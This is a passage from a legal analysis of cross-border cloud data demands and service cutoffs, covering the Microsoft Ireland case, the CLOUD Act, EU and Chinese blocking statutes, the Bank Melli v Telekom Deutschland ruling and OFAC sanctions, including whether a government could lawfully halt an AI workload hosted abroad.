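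Ireland had filed a brief in the appeals court in 2014, formally supporting neither side, and it filed another in the Supreme Court. It did not accept that data stored in Ireland was outside its jurisdiction just because an American company could reach it from the United States. It thought prosecutors should use the treaty, and it offered to consider a request "as expeditiously as possible". Ireland's response was much milder than France's requisition of Dresser France in 1982, but Ireland also had less at stake, because prosecutors wanted a copy of one customer's emails and nobody in Ireland would lose a job or a service if Microsoft sent it.

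The treaty offer also weakened the claim that prosecutors had no other way to get these emails, though it didn't help with countries that had no treaty or with files that Google moved around. Carney noted that the US government had asked American courts to give more weight to foreign bank secrecy laws in a private lawsuit against Arab Bank; its position on foreign sovereignty seems to have depended partly on who wanted the documents.

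The Supreme Court heard argument on February 27, 2018. The next month, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data in their possession, custody or control wherever they store it. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the amended law, and both sides agreed that the original dispute was over. On April 17, the Court declared the case moot, vacated the Second Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for dismissal. Lawyers can still cite the 2016 opinion for its reasoning, but it no longer binds any court.

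### From copying a file to stopping a machine

To retrieve an email from Dublin, an employee in Redmond enters a request. Software in Dublin finds the message on a disk and sends back a copy, which the employee passes to prosecutors. The typing and the disclosure happen in the United States, while the reading and copying happen in Ireland, so in ordinary terms the employee is doing something in both countries. The judges agreed on how the retrieval works, but they disagreed because *Morrison* required them to choose one of these events as the one that counted, and the 1986 statute gave them little help.

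If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop a customer's workload in Dublin, an employee would again type a command in Redmond, and software in Dublin would shut the program down. No court in the Microsoft case decided where such a shutdown would take place, because the Stored Communications Act doesn't give prosecutors the power to order one. Some of the judges' arguments apply to a shutdown better than others.

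Francis's reasoning would make the command an act in the United States, since Microsoft would only have to give an instruction from its own offices. Jacobs's point about touching some keys supports the same conclusion. The majority's reasoning would put the act in Ireland, and more convincingly than it did for the emails, because a retrieved file is at least read in the United States. When a program stops in Dublin, the machine, the interruption and probably most of the people who notice are outside the United States.

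The disclosure argument would help the government little here, because a halt order doesn't require disclosure. A judge could agree with Cabranes that the email warrant was domestic and still find that an order to stop a machine in Ireland was extraterritorial. Raggi's distinction between orders to people and searches of places would help the government more, since a halt order is also addressed to a company in the United States. But she also relied on Microsoft's freedom to move the emails whenever it wanted, and whether Microsoft is equally free to shut down a paying customer's program depends on the contract. The Philadelphia judge's point about copying would also count against the government, because customers keep their emails when Microsoft copies them but lose the use of a program when Microsoft stops it.

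In an American court, where the act takes place matters mainly when a statute is unclear. Lynch wrote that nothing in the Constitution prevents Congress from applying its laws to Americans or foreigners abroad, and Carney agreed that Congress could extend the warrant power to foreign servers. If Congress clearly authorized orders to stop machines overseas, a judge would not need to decide whether the act took place in Redmond or Dublin. That question would matter much more if the government sought the same result under an older law that didn't mention foreign machines.

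Ireland could still object to the shutdown even if an American statute clearly authorized it. If a command counts as an act only in the country where someone types it, Ireland could also order Microsoft's staff in Dublin to stop a machine in Virginia, provided their accounts allowed it, and call that a domestic matter. Even Jacobs, who would have enforced the warrant, wanted Congress to consider whether other governments might demand data in the United States through American companies' local offices.

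## The US CLOUD Act and the limits of what it compels

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, ended the Microsoft dispute when President Trump signed it on March 23, 2018. It settled the judges' disagreement in the government's favor, and it also lets the US government make agreements under which foreign police can send demands directly to American companies.

### The duty to produce data

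The part of the CLOUD Act that worries Europeans is a single sentence, section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires a provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" a customer's communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. These duties come from the older Stored Communications Act, so investigators still need the legal process that statute already required.

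The legal process US investigators need depends on the data they want. With a subpoena, they can get a customer's name, address, login times, network address and means of payment. For other records, they need a judge to find specific facts suggesting the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For the contents of files and messages, they normally get a warrant, which requires probable cause. The statute also lets them subpoena some contents if they notify the customer, and a court can allow them to delay the notice. But prosecutors have mostly used warrants since 2010, when a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails.

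The CLOUD Act's disclosure duty applies to services that carry messages and to services that offer the public computer storage or processing, including rented cloud machines. An online shop isn't covered merely because it uses the internet.

The CLOUD Act reaches data stored abroad through the term "control." *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice's white paper on the Act, cites the explanatory report on the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Under that report, control covers data outside a country that a person can freely produce from inside it. Microsoft's compliance staff had this kind of control in the Dublin email case.

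It is harder to say whether an American parent must produce data held by a foreign subsidiary, and the Justice Department says only that it depends on the facts. If the parent's engineers administer the subsidiary's servers, a judge would very likely find that the parent controls the data. A parent that owns shares in a foreign company with entirely separate systems and staff would have a better argument that it does not control the data.

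The Act also covers foreign providers that are under a US court's jurisdiction, and a company can come under it by doing enough business in the country. According to the white paper, judges in civil cases about websites have decided jurisdiction by looking at how interactive a site was, whether the company promoted it to local customers, and how many of them used it. A German cloud company with thousands of customers in Texas could therefore receive a warrant for files in Frankfurt, while one that serves only German hospitals probably could not. If the German company's only American presence were a small sales subsidiary, a court could give orders to the subsidiary, which might be unable to access the files.

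### Agreements with other governments

The other half of the Act deals with foreign governments seeking data from American providers. US law generally forbids these providers to give the contents of messages to foreign governments. Before 2018, British police investigating a British suspect for a crime against a British victim could not get the suspect's emails directly from an American company. They had to ask the US government under a mutual legal assistance treaty. *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a policy brief from the think tank CSIS, cites a 2013 US estimate that the average wait was about ten months.

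Section 2523 allows the US government to make executive agreements under which each country lifts its legal barriers to the other's qualifying orders, so investigators can serve those orders directly on providers. The orders must concern serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. The US Attorney General must certify to Congress that the partner protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress reviews each agreement again every five years.

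A CLOUD Act agreement doesn't oblige any company to comply with a foreign order. It only removes the legal bar to complying, and the country that issued the order has to enforce it under its own law. The Act forbids partner countries to use an agreement to target Americans or people in the United States, but it doesn't impose the reverse limit on US investigators, so a partner that wants one has to negotiate for it.

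The US government concluded CLOUD Act agreements with the United Kingdom in October 2019 and with Australia in December 2021. Under the British agreement, US prosecutors need Britain's permission before using data from British providers as evidence in a death penalty case, and British prosecutors need American permission to use data from US providers in cases that raise free speech concerns.

There are still no other agreements. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, reports that talks with the European Union and Canada have stalled, although US Senator Ron Wyden, in a letter about a Canadian surveillance bill, described the Canadian talks as ongoing. Daskal, a former White House security official, also criticizes the British government for using its agreement to support an order that Apple make encrypted data readable. The Act specifies that agreements can't create new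 duties to decrypt.

### How a provider can object

Under section 2703(h) of the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider has 14 days after receiving a US demand for the contents of a customer's communications to ask a judge to cancel or change it. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure creates a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". While the judge considers the motion, the provider must preserve the data but normally doesn't have to hand it over. It may also tell the foreign government about the demand, even under a secrecy order, if the customer is a national or resident of that country.

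Winning takes more than filing. The judge must find that disclosure would actually break the foreign law, that the customer really is a foreigner living abroad, and that the interests of justice favor the provider. On this last point the judge performs a comity analysis, weighing:

- the interests of the United States and of the foreign government;
- the penalties that the provider or its employees would face;
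- the customer's location, nationality and ties to the United States;
- the provider's own ties to the United States;
- how much the investigation needs the data, and whether investigators could get it in time by a less damaging route.

A judge can therefore agree that disclosure would be illegal abroad and still order it.

A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force and its own laws give providers similar opportunities to object. At most, Britain and Australia qualify, so a provider cannot use the motion to invoke French or German law, however severe the conflict. Limiting the motion to countries with agreements is strange, because an agreement already removes most of the conflicts that the motion is meant to resolve.

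For every other country, Congress left the courts' ordinary comity rules unchanged. The U.S. Department of Justice expects judges to weigh the interests of both countries in much the same way, but the provider gets no automatic pause and no statutory right to alert the foreign government. It also faces precedents like the Bank of Nova Scotia case, which the bank lost. The department mentions gentler options, such as narrowing the demand, negotiating or using a treaty, but prosecutors choose among them.

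### A warrant for files in Paris

Suppose the FBI suspects an engineering company in Lyon of paying bribes through a bank in New York. The company keeps its internal files with an American cloud provider, in Paris data centers that the provider's French subsidiary runs.

Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to ask a business for its own data before going to its cloud provider, if this is practical and won't compromise the investigation. Here the company is the suspect and might delete the evidence, so the agents go to the provider. They give a federal judge in New York a sworn statement showing probable cause and describing the files they want. The judge issues the warrant, along with an order forbidding the provider to tell its customer. Department policy generally limits these secrecy orders to a year or less. The agents then serve the warrant on the provider's legal department in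 the United States.

The provider first works out whether it controls the files. It does, because its American staff can reach the storage system in Paris, and under section 2713 the files' location is irrelevant. Its lawyers may worry about Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts disclosure to authorities outside the EU. But France has no executive agreement with the United States, so the provider can't file the special motion. It could still ask the judge to consider comity and argue that the agents should send a treaty request to Paris. Prosecutors would answer that the money passed through New York and that a treaty request could take many months. The provider would probably lose, and if it still refused, the judge could hold it in contempt.

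Whether the agents receive readable files depends on who holds the encryption keys. Cloud providers routinely encrypt the files they store, but a provider that manages the keys can also decrypt them. In that case, an employee collects the files, the provider's software decrypts them, and the provider sends the agents a readable copy. The originals stay in Paris, and the engineers in Lyon go on working with them. Because of the secrecy order, the company may not find out for a year.

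If the company encrypted its files before uploading them and keeps the only key on its own hardware in Lyon, the provider still has to hand over the encrypted data, along with records of who logged in, when, and how they paid. The CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make the provider decrypt anything, although it doesn't rule out a duty to do so under another law. Apple's optional encryption for cloud storage is similar in that, according to Lawfare, only the user has the key, so Apple can't give the police readable contents. To read the Lyon company's files, investigators would need to get the key from the company, probably through the French authorities.

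Many businesses fall between these two cases. If a business wants a cloud database to search its files, or an AI model to summarize them, the provider's machines have to work on readable data, at least briefly. Chavez notes that encryption alone doesn't protect the data then. Confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from the machine's operator during processing, can increasingly protect data while AI models run, but it isn't yet a complete solution, especially for large-scale training. Customer-held keys therefore protect an archive much better than an application in daily use.

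### What providers and Microsoft's witness have disclosed

It's hard to count how often US investigators obtain European companies' files in this way. Amazon's cloud business reported in 2025 that it had not given the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States since it began tracking the figure in 2020. According to Chavez, Microsoft disclosed in its report for the second half of 2025 that it had handed over content belonging to a European enterprise customer. These reports suggest that such disclosures are rare, but they're incomplete because companies can publish national security demands only in broad numerical ranges and after a delay, and they count sealed orders without describing them.

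On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath before a French Senate committee investigating public procurement. The committee asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He said that he could not, but that it had never happened.

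The first half of Carniaux's answer attracted more attention than the second, although the senators could have read most of it in section 2713. No executive of a company under US jurisdiction could honestly have promised more, at least for data the company can read. The second half was more informative, and the later disclosure about a European enterprise customer doesn't necessarily contradict it, since he was answering a question about French data. But a record of few disclosures is only partly reassuring, because a hospital or ministry choosing a provider for the next ten years also has to consider what a future US government might demand.

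### The American defense and the European objections

The US government maintains that the Act created no new power. According to the Justice Department, American courts had always been able to order companies to produce data the companies controlled, the Second Circuit departed from that rule in 2016, and Congress restored it. Daskal also thinks critics have mischaracterized the Act as a new surveillance authority, since it changed neither the standards nor the process for obtaining data. This account describes the older bank cases fairly, but the Act made a practical difference to prosecutors in New York, who could now get emails stored in Dublin that the appeals court had refused them.

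The department's other main argument is that many countries claim the same power. The Budapest Convention, which had more than 60 members in 2019, requires each member to be able to order companies in its territory to produce data the companies control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The white paper lists countries that assert this authority, including France and Ireland, though Ireland's inclusion is somewhat at odds with its position in the Microsoft case.

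Belgium can order a Belgian cloud company to produce an American customer's files, but few American businesses keep their files with Belgian cloud companies, while American companies dominate the European market. Even if American and European laws are alike, they therefore expose far more European data to American investigators than American data to European investigators.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio renewed the defense in a memo to US diplomats dated November 23, 2026. Reuters reviewed the memo, which the State Department has not published. EconoTimes (2026) reports that diplomats have until December 19 to raise the subject with foreign governments. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), they are to say that the American system has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and judicial review, and that many other countries have similar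 rules. They are also to say that the Act should not be equated with Chinese laws that make companies turn over data without due process or a right of appeal.

Rubio's concern is largely commercial. The memo names France's SecNumCloud, a security certification with safeguards against legal demands from outside the EU, and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set sovereignty criteria for public purchasing. It also mentions debates in Malaysia. Rubio warns that such measures could shut American companies out of public contracts and growing markets.

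The comparison with China is reasonable but limited. An independent judge has to approve a warrant, and providers do challenge demands in court. But the CLOUD Act's warrant requirement covers only one of the ways Washington can obtain data. The safeguards Rubio cites belong to criminal procedure, and Europeans also object to intelligence collection. Surveillance of foreigners under Section 702, for example, doesn't require a probable-cause warrant for each target. That authority lapsed in June 2026 during a fight in Congress over renewing it, but collection under existing certifications continues into 2027, according to Chavez.

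The two sides also apply different tests to cloud providers. American officials think a lawful order should reach any data the provider controls. Under SecNumCloud and the EU proposal, the test is whether a foreign government can compel the provider at all. Better safeguards on US warrants would reduce the harm that Europeans fear, but they wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires independence from foreign orders. An EU agreement wouldn't satisfy it either, although it would reduce conflicts for companies and could give European governments notice of some demands.

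### No power to switch anything off

The CLOUD Act doesn't give the US government a way to suspend a service. Section 2713 covers preserving, backing up and disclosing data, and a provider can do all three while the customer's programs keep running. A preservation request requires the provider to keep existing records for 90 days, which the government can extend by another 90. The executive agreements also cover only access to data. If prosecutors wanted Microsoft to close the Lyon company's account or shut down its machines in Paris, they would need to use a different law.

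A disclosure order could still help the government prepare to halt a harmful AI system. Someone has to find the accounts running the system before a provider can stop it. Login times, network addresses and payment details could link one known account to others, but investigators would need a suspect account to start from. The white paper states that warrants don't permit indiscriminate or bulk collection, so the Act offers no obvious way to make a provider search every customer's machines for copies of a program.

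Politicians nevertheless talk about the CLOUD Act and the "kill switch" together, partly because both depend on the same few American companies. A minister whose ministry's email runs on Microsoft's servers has reason to worry that someone could read it or cut it off, and switching to a European supplier seems to solve both problems. The CLOUD Act's name is also memorable and mentions the cloud, whereas the main sanctions statute dates from 1977 and rarely comes up in discussions of data centers.

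The two subjects became more closely linked in 2026. After the June order against Anthropic's models, Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said that the United States had a real kill switch over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Rubio responded with a cable on July 16 telling diplomats that there was no government "magic button", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. He had already told them in February to oppose data sovereignty rules, as CP24 (2026) reported, and the November memo was at least his fourth such directive in a year. The cables deal with different powers, but they all oppose foreign restrictions on American technology companies, which can make the two subjects look like a single dispute.

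The confusion can lead customers to buy the wrong protection. If the Lyon company holds its own encryption keys, a CLOUD Act warrant yields little that investigators can read, but the company still loses its files if the provider closes its account. A second copy with another provider would keep the company working after a cutoff but would not stop American investigators from obtaining the first copy.

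## Foreign blocking statutes and the Telekom Deutschland case

Blocking statutes, like the one Britain used against the pipeline controls in 1982, give a company a legal reason to refuse foreign orders, and they may lead the foreign government to drop its demand. They can also leave the company facing a penalty whether it obeys the order or refuses. Some cover sanctions and trade restrictions, while others cover only the transfer of evidence or data.

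### The EU regulation and its annex

The EU's main blocking statute is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), a response to American laws that penalized foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex. People and companies subject to the regulation may not comply with those laws, directly or through a subsidiary, "actively or by deliberate omission". European courts may not recognize or enforce foreign judgments that give effect to them. Anyone subject to the regulation whose trade suffers because of a listed law can sue whoever caused the damage, and a court can seize and sell the defendant's assets in the EU, including shares in European companies, to pay for it.

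The ban applies to every company incorporated in the EU, whoever owns it, and to people who live there or are there for work. Amazon's German subsidiary and an American engineer posted to Dublin therefore have to follow it, but Amazon itself, a Delaware corporation, does not. Each member state sets its own penalties. In Germany the maximum fine is €500,000, and the authorities don't appear to have ever fined anyone under the ban.

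A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the foreign law if refusing would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. The Commission decides with a committee of member states. Its criteria include whether the company has a parent in the country that passed the law, whether it might go bankrupt, whether Europe might lose a strategic service, and whether there is a threat to human life. Under the Commission's guidance, the ban still applies while a company waits for an answer.

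The annex currently lists only American measures on Cuba and Iran, according to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* It doesn't include the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind American sanctions, or the general export control rules. The closest entry is a set of regulations restricting re-exports of American goods, technology and services to Iran. The blocking statute therefore doesn't cover a Commerce Department order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, or a presidential emergency order to stop machines in Frankfurt. German legal commentators also read each entry as referring to the law as it stood when the EU listed it, so the EU may have to update the annex when the US amends a listed law.

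### How long it takes to list a law

The Commission adds a law through a delegated act, a type of EU legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. They have two months to object, and either can extend this by four more. If both say early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

In 2018 the process took three months. The United States announced on May 8 that it would restore its Iran sanctions, the Commission adopted the new annex on June 6, and the annex took effect on August 7. That was just in time, because the United States was bringing the sanctions back in stages. But the Commission was reviving entries for a dispute it had known about since the 1990s, and it knew from the American announcement what was coming.

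The EU has been much slower to protect the International Criminal Court. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order authorizing sanctions against people who help the court investigate Americans or US allies. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights organization Al-Haq, urged the EU in April 2025 to list that order under its blocking statute. On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself. The Commission said five days later that it wasn't yet ready to use the statute, and on December 4 the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, again avoided a clear answer, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

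One of the American waivers that let companies keep dealing with the court expires on April 7, 2027. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) calls on the Commission to act before then. With the ordinary two-month wait, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about February 7. If Parliament or the Council took the full six months, it would already be too late.

The delay is mostly a political choice. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating as Kallas Calls Blocking Statute* (2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, regards the statute as a last resort. Listing the order would forbid European banks and technology companies to drop the ICC as a customer, but they could still face American penalties for keeping it. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) notes that the order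 forbids US persons to provide services to those it designates. The listing wouldn't bind American suppliers, so an American software company would still have to obey the order.

### Telekom Deutschland and Bank Melli Iran

The leading case on the regulation, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), concerns a company that switched off a customer's communications. Bank Melli, which belongs to the Iranian state, had a branch in Germany. Telekom Deutschland supplied its telephone and internet connections, which the bank needed to do business from its German offices and had always paid for on time. Telekom belonged to a group that made about half its turnover in the United States.

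On November 5, 2018, the United States restored its secondary sanctions on Iran, which let it penalize foreigners who deal with listed Iranian companies, including Bank Melli, even outside the United States. On November 16, Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank, effective immediately, and did the same to at least four other listed companies with links to Iran. The bank went to court in Hamburg, and on November 28 the court ordered Telekom to keep the connections running until the normal notice periods ended, in some cases in January 2021. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason.

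The bank argued that Telekom had ended the contract only because of the American sanctions. Telekom replied that it could end a contract at any time. German courts disagreed about whether the EU ban applied, since no US authority had ordered Telekom to act. A court in Cologne thought such an order was necessary, but the higher regional court in Hamburg thought it wasn't and referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in March 2020.

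The Court of Justice agreed with the Hamburg court. It reasoned that the listed laws work largely by threat, so a ban that applied only after an individual order would fail to prevent most of the compliance it targeted. Bank Melli could also rely on the ban in an ordinary contract dispute, without waiting for a government to fine Telekom.

The court then considered how to prove why a company had ended a contract. Under German rules, the bank would have had to prove Telekom's motive, but the evidence was inside Telekom and might be a business secret. The court ruled that companies may end contracts without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that a company was complying with a listed law, the company must prove that it wasn't. Telekom had cut off several companies on the same sanctions list eleven days after the sanctions returned.

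If Telekom had broken the ban, German law would make its termination of the contracts void, and they would continue. The Court of Justice allowed this, but only if the result wasn't disproportionate for Telekom. The Hamburg judges had to weigh the EU's interest in resisting the American sanctions against the likelihood and size of Telekom's potential losses in the United States. They could also count Telekom's failure to apply for a permit against it.

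In October 2022, the Hamburg court examined Telekom's motives and found that Telekom had broken the ban. It held that the ban applied whether or not the American sanctions covered these contracts, because the test was what Telekom believed when it ended them. Some German lawyers have criticized this part of the ruling for punishing a state of mind. They argue that if the American law didn't forbid the service, Telekom had nothing to comply with, and the European ban becomes broader than the law it is supposed to block.

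A later case concerned Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for banks and investors. It had frozen the accounts of a customer affected by the Iran sanctions and, unlike Telekom, had asked the Commission for a permit. The higher regional court in Frankfurt decided in 2023 that enforcing the ban before the Commission's decision was final would normally be disproportionate. In March 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that approach, holding that judges must weigh the interests themselves even while a permit application is pending.

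The proportionality test works against the regulation's purpose because it helps the companies with the most to lose in America, which are also the most likely to obey the US government. A cloud provider's German subsidiary could argue that it depends on its American parent for nearly all its software, and that defying the parent's government might put it out of business. Telekom had a weaker version of the same argument, with half its group's turnover at stake.

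### Laws against handing over data

France has had a blocking statute for evidence since 1968. As amended in 1980, it forbids anyone to request or hand over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless a treaty or other law allows it. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. For decades prosecutors hardly used it. In the best-known conviction, a French lawyer was fined €10,000 for seeking information for American litigation, and France's highest criminal court upheld the fine in 2007. Since April 2022, companies that receive a foreign request have had to report it to a French government office, which has a month to tell them whether the law applies. A company can show the office's opinion to an American judge, who might otherwise doubt that France takes the law seriously.

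Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment or official demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article is not a complete ban, because it leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advises companies to check whether they have a legal basis for the disclosure and whether one of the GDPR's transfer rules permits it. The American demand alone satisfies neither requirement. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is a far more serious threat to a hyperscaler than the French fine.

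Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, does something similar for non-personal data, such as a factory's machine records. Cloud providers must take technical, legal and organizational steps to prevent foreign governments from getting data held in the EU when their access would conflict with European or national law. Where no treaty applies, a provider may still comply if the foreign legal system requires demands to be specific, proportionate and supported by stated reasons, lets a court review objections, and allows that court to consider interests protected by European law. An American search warrant could plausibly meet these conditions. A provider that complies must hand over as little data as possible and tell the customer first, unless law enforcement requires secrecy.

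Switzerland's rule is older and broader. Under Article 271 of its Criminal Code, anyone who performs an official act for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission faces up to three years in prison in ordinary cases. Collecting evidence counts as an official act, even when a private person does it. In 2021, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Justice Department. Because Article 271 protects the state's monopoly on official acts and not just its data, it could in principle apply to acts other than disclosure.

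### China's blocking laws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without government approval. It covers all kinds of data and lists no exceptions for companies that face penalties abroad. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company up to five million yuan and suspend its business.

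In January 2021, China's Commerce Ministry issued blocking rules against foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. Companies must report such a restriction within 30 days, and the ministry can then issue a prohibition order forbidding anyone to comply with it. As in Europe, companies can apply for an exemption, and victims can sue those who obey the foreign law. But China doesn't have to amend an annex or wait out an objection period, so the ministry could respond in days. It published no prohibition order in the first four years, perhaps because an order would have forced Chinese banks to choose between obeying Beijing and keeping access to dollars.

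The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 covers foreign measures aimed at China itself. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory restrictions against Chinese citizens and organizations. Victims can sue for damages and an order to stop. Unlike the EU regulation, the article isn't limited to locally incorporated companies, so as written it also covers an American parent. Implementing rules of March 2025 let government departments summon offenders and order them to correct their conduct. The rules also specify countermeasures, including restrictions on trade, investment and access to data.

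All this makes a Chinese threat harder to predict than a European one, so a company with factories or customers in China may take it more seriously. But the threat's force depends on how much the company has to lose in China. Amazon and Microsoft have much less cloud business there than in Europe, and licensed Chinese companies operate the Amazon- and Microsoft-branded cloud regions there.

### How American judges respond

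In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), two people injured when a French-built plane crashed in Iowa sued its manufacturers, which the French state owned. When they asked for documents, the companies replied that the 1968 law made it a crime to hand them over except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for gathering evidence abroad.

The US Supreme Court decided that using the Convention was optional. It also held that a foreign blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order a party before it to produce evidence, even if producing it breaks the foreign law. The judge should weigh the two countries' interests, how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, and whether the other side could get it another way. Four justices would have required courts to normally try the Convention first.

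Judges since then have usually ordered production. They tend to consider how likely prosecution is, so a law that a country rarely enforces carries little weight. In 2019, a federal court in California ordered a company to produce a British employee's emails despite its objections under the GDPR. The same year, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had withheld records about a suspected North Korean front company, although China's government had objected and wanted the investigators to use a treaty. There are exceptions, such as a 2018 case in which a judge in Arizona told an American utility to use the Hague Convention to get evidence from a French manufacturer.

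These cases concern disclosure, but American courts have been no more lenient about trade. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), executives of a Pennsylvania company faced charges over sales to Cuba through foreign affiliates. They argued that Canadian, British and EU blocking laws had compelled those sales. The judge disagreed, because the laws forbade companies to obey the American embargo but didn't require anyone to sell to Cuba. A court could apply the same reasoning to a cloud provider, since a European ban on obeying a halt order isn't quite the same as a European order to keep a particular workload running. However, a host state could also order a company to continue its work, as France did in 1982.

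The CLOUD Act gives providers a comity motion, but only against demands for data. A provider resisting a halt order would have to rely on the general rules, and would probably have to persuade a judge before the order's deadline.

### When headquarters sends the command

Suppose the US government orders Amazon to stop an AI workload in every region, and an engineer in Seattle sends a command that stops the machines in Frankfurt a few minutes later. Nobody has broken the EU blocking regulation, because its annex doesn't currently list the American law behind the order. By the time the Commission could add that law, the customer would probably have moved elsewhere or given up.

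Listing the emergency powers statute in advance would remove that delay, but the ban would still not apply to the engineer who acted, who works in the United States for a company incorporated there. The ban does apply to the German subsidiary, but its staff may have done nothing. A customer could argue that the subsidiary complied by deliberate omission, because it let the parent stop machines that the subsidiary had a duty to keep running. This argument might succeed if the subsidiary's own technicians could have cut the parent's access and chose not to, but it is hard to identify an omission if they had no such power.

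Data laws would help even less, because stopping a program doesn't send its data to anyone. Shutting it down therefore isn't forbidden by Article 48 of the GDPR, Article 32 of the Data Act, the French evidence law or Article 36 of China's Data Security Law. Swiss prosecutors might have a case under Article 271 if an employee in Zurich shut down a machine on the US government's instructions. If someone in Seattle sent the command, prosecutors would first have to show that someone had acted on Swiss soil, a problem much like the one that divided the judges in the Microsoft Ireland case.

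A court order to restart the machines would help the customer more than a fine would. Bank Melli got its order twelve days after Telekom's first notice, and Telekom could obey because it ran the network in Germany. A Frankfurt judge could rule that the customer's contract was still in force and order the subsidiary to resume service. But the subsidiary, like a court-appointed administrator, could do little without the parent's software.

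The regulation's damages clause could worry Amazon most. It lets a victim recover from whoever caused the harm, even if that person isn't subject to the ban. If the American law involved is listed in the regulation, a customer could sue the American parent and ask a court to seize its shares in the German subsidiary. European judges have not settled whether a parent that obeyed its own government "caused" the damage, and they might again consider proportionality. Any seizure would also come long after the service had stopped.

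The threat of European liability could still matter before a cutoff took effect. If Washington announced one with a six-month waiver, as it did with the criminal court, Amazon's lawyers could cite that liability when asking the Treasury for a license or an exception. An order that took effect within the hour would leave no time for that, and Amazon would probably worry more about an American prosecution than about a German lawsuit several years away.

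A blocking statute could hinder a shutdown even when the host state wants one. If the AI system were attacking hospitals, the threat to human life would be a good reason for the Commission to permit compliance with the American order. The engineer in Seattle wouldn't need that permit, but if the EU had already listed the American law, technicians in Frankfurt who followed the order before the permit arrived would risk breaking the ban, unless Germany gave its own order to stop.

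## Sanctions that cut customers off: Amsterdam Trade Bank, the ICC and Nayara

Telekom Deutschland cut off Bank Melli although no American official had told it to. Sanctions usually work without such orders. A government publishes the name of a person or company, dealing with that party becomes an offense, and each supplier has to work out for itself what to stop. To the customer, it can look as if a foreign government ordered its email shut off, even if no official there had considered its email at all.

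### How a listing becomes a cutoff

The US government's power to impose these sanctions comes mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad and issues an executive order describing whom the government may sanction. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then adds names to a public list. In August 2026 it listed Tomoko Akane, the president of the International Criminal Court (ICC), identifying her by details such as her date and place of birth, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026). A listing doesn't have to name the companies that serve the listed person, such as Microsoft or a bank.

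Once a party is on the list, US persons must freeze any of its property they hold and may not supply funds, goods or services for its benefit. The same applies to any unlisted company in which listed parties own half or more. "US persons" include American companies and their foreign branches but, under most IEEPA programs, not subsidiaries formed under foreign law. This exception is of little use to a cloud service, because the parent may not use its subsidiary to serve a listed customer.

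OFAC often softens a listing with a general license, a public permission that companies can use without applying. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) allowed 30 days for winding up dealings with people it had listed on the same day as Akane, provided that any payment to them went into a blocked account. But a supplier doesn't have to use the whole period. OFAC can impose civil fines without proving that a company meant to break the rules, and a single account brings a hyperscaler very little revenue. Cutting off a customer unnecessarily risks a contract claim and some bad press, so the company's lawyers have good reason to suspend service before checking whether they have to.

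In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would shut off Creative Cloud and Document Cloud for all customers in Venezuela to comply with a US executive order (Christakis, 2025, *When Governments Pull the Plug*). The order had blocked the property of Venezuela's government, not that of private subscribers. Within weeks, after talks with US officials, Adobe obtained a license and restored the service.

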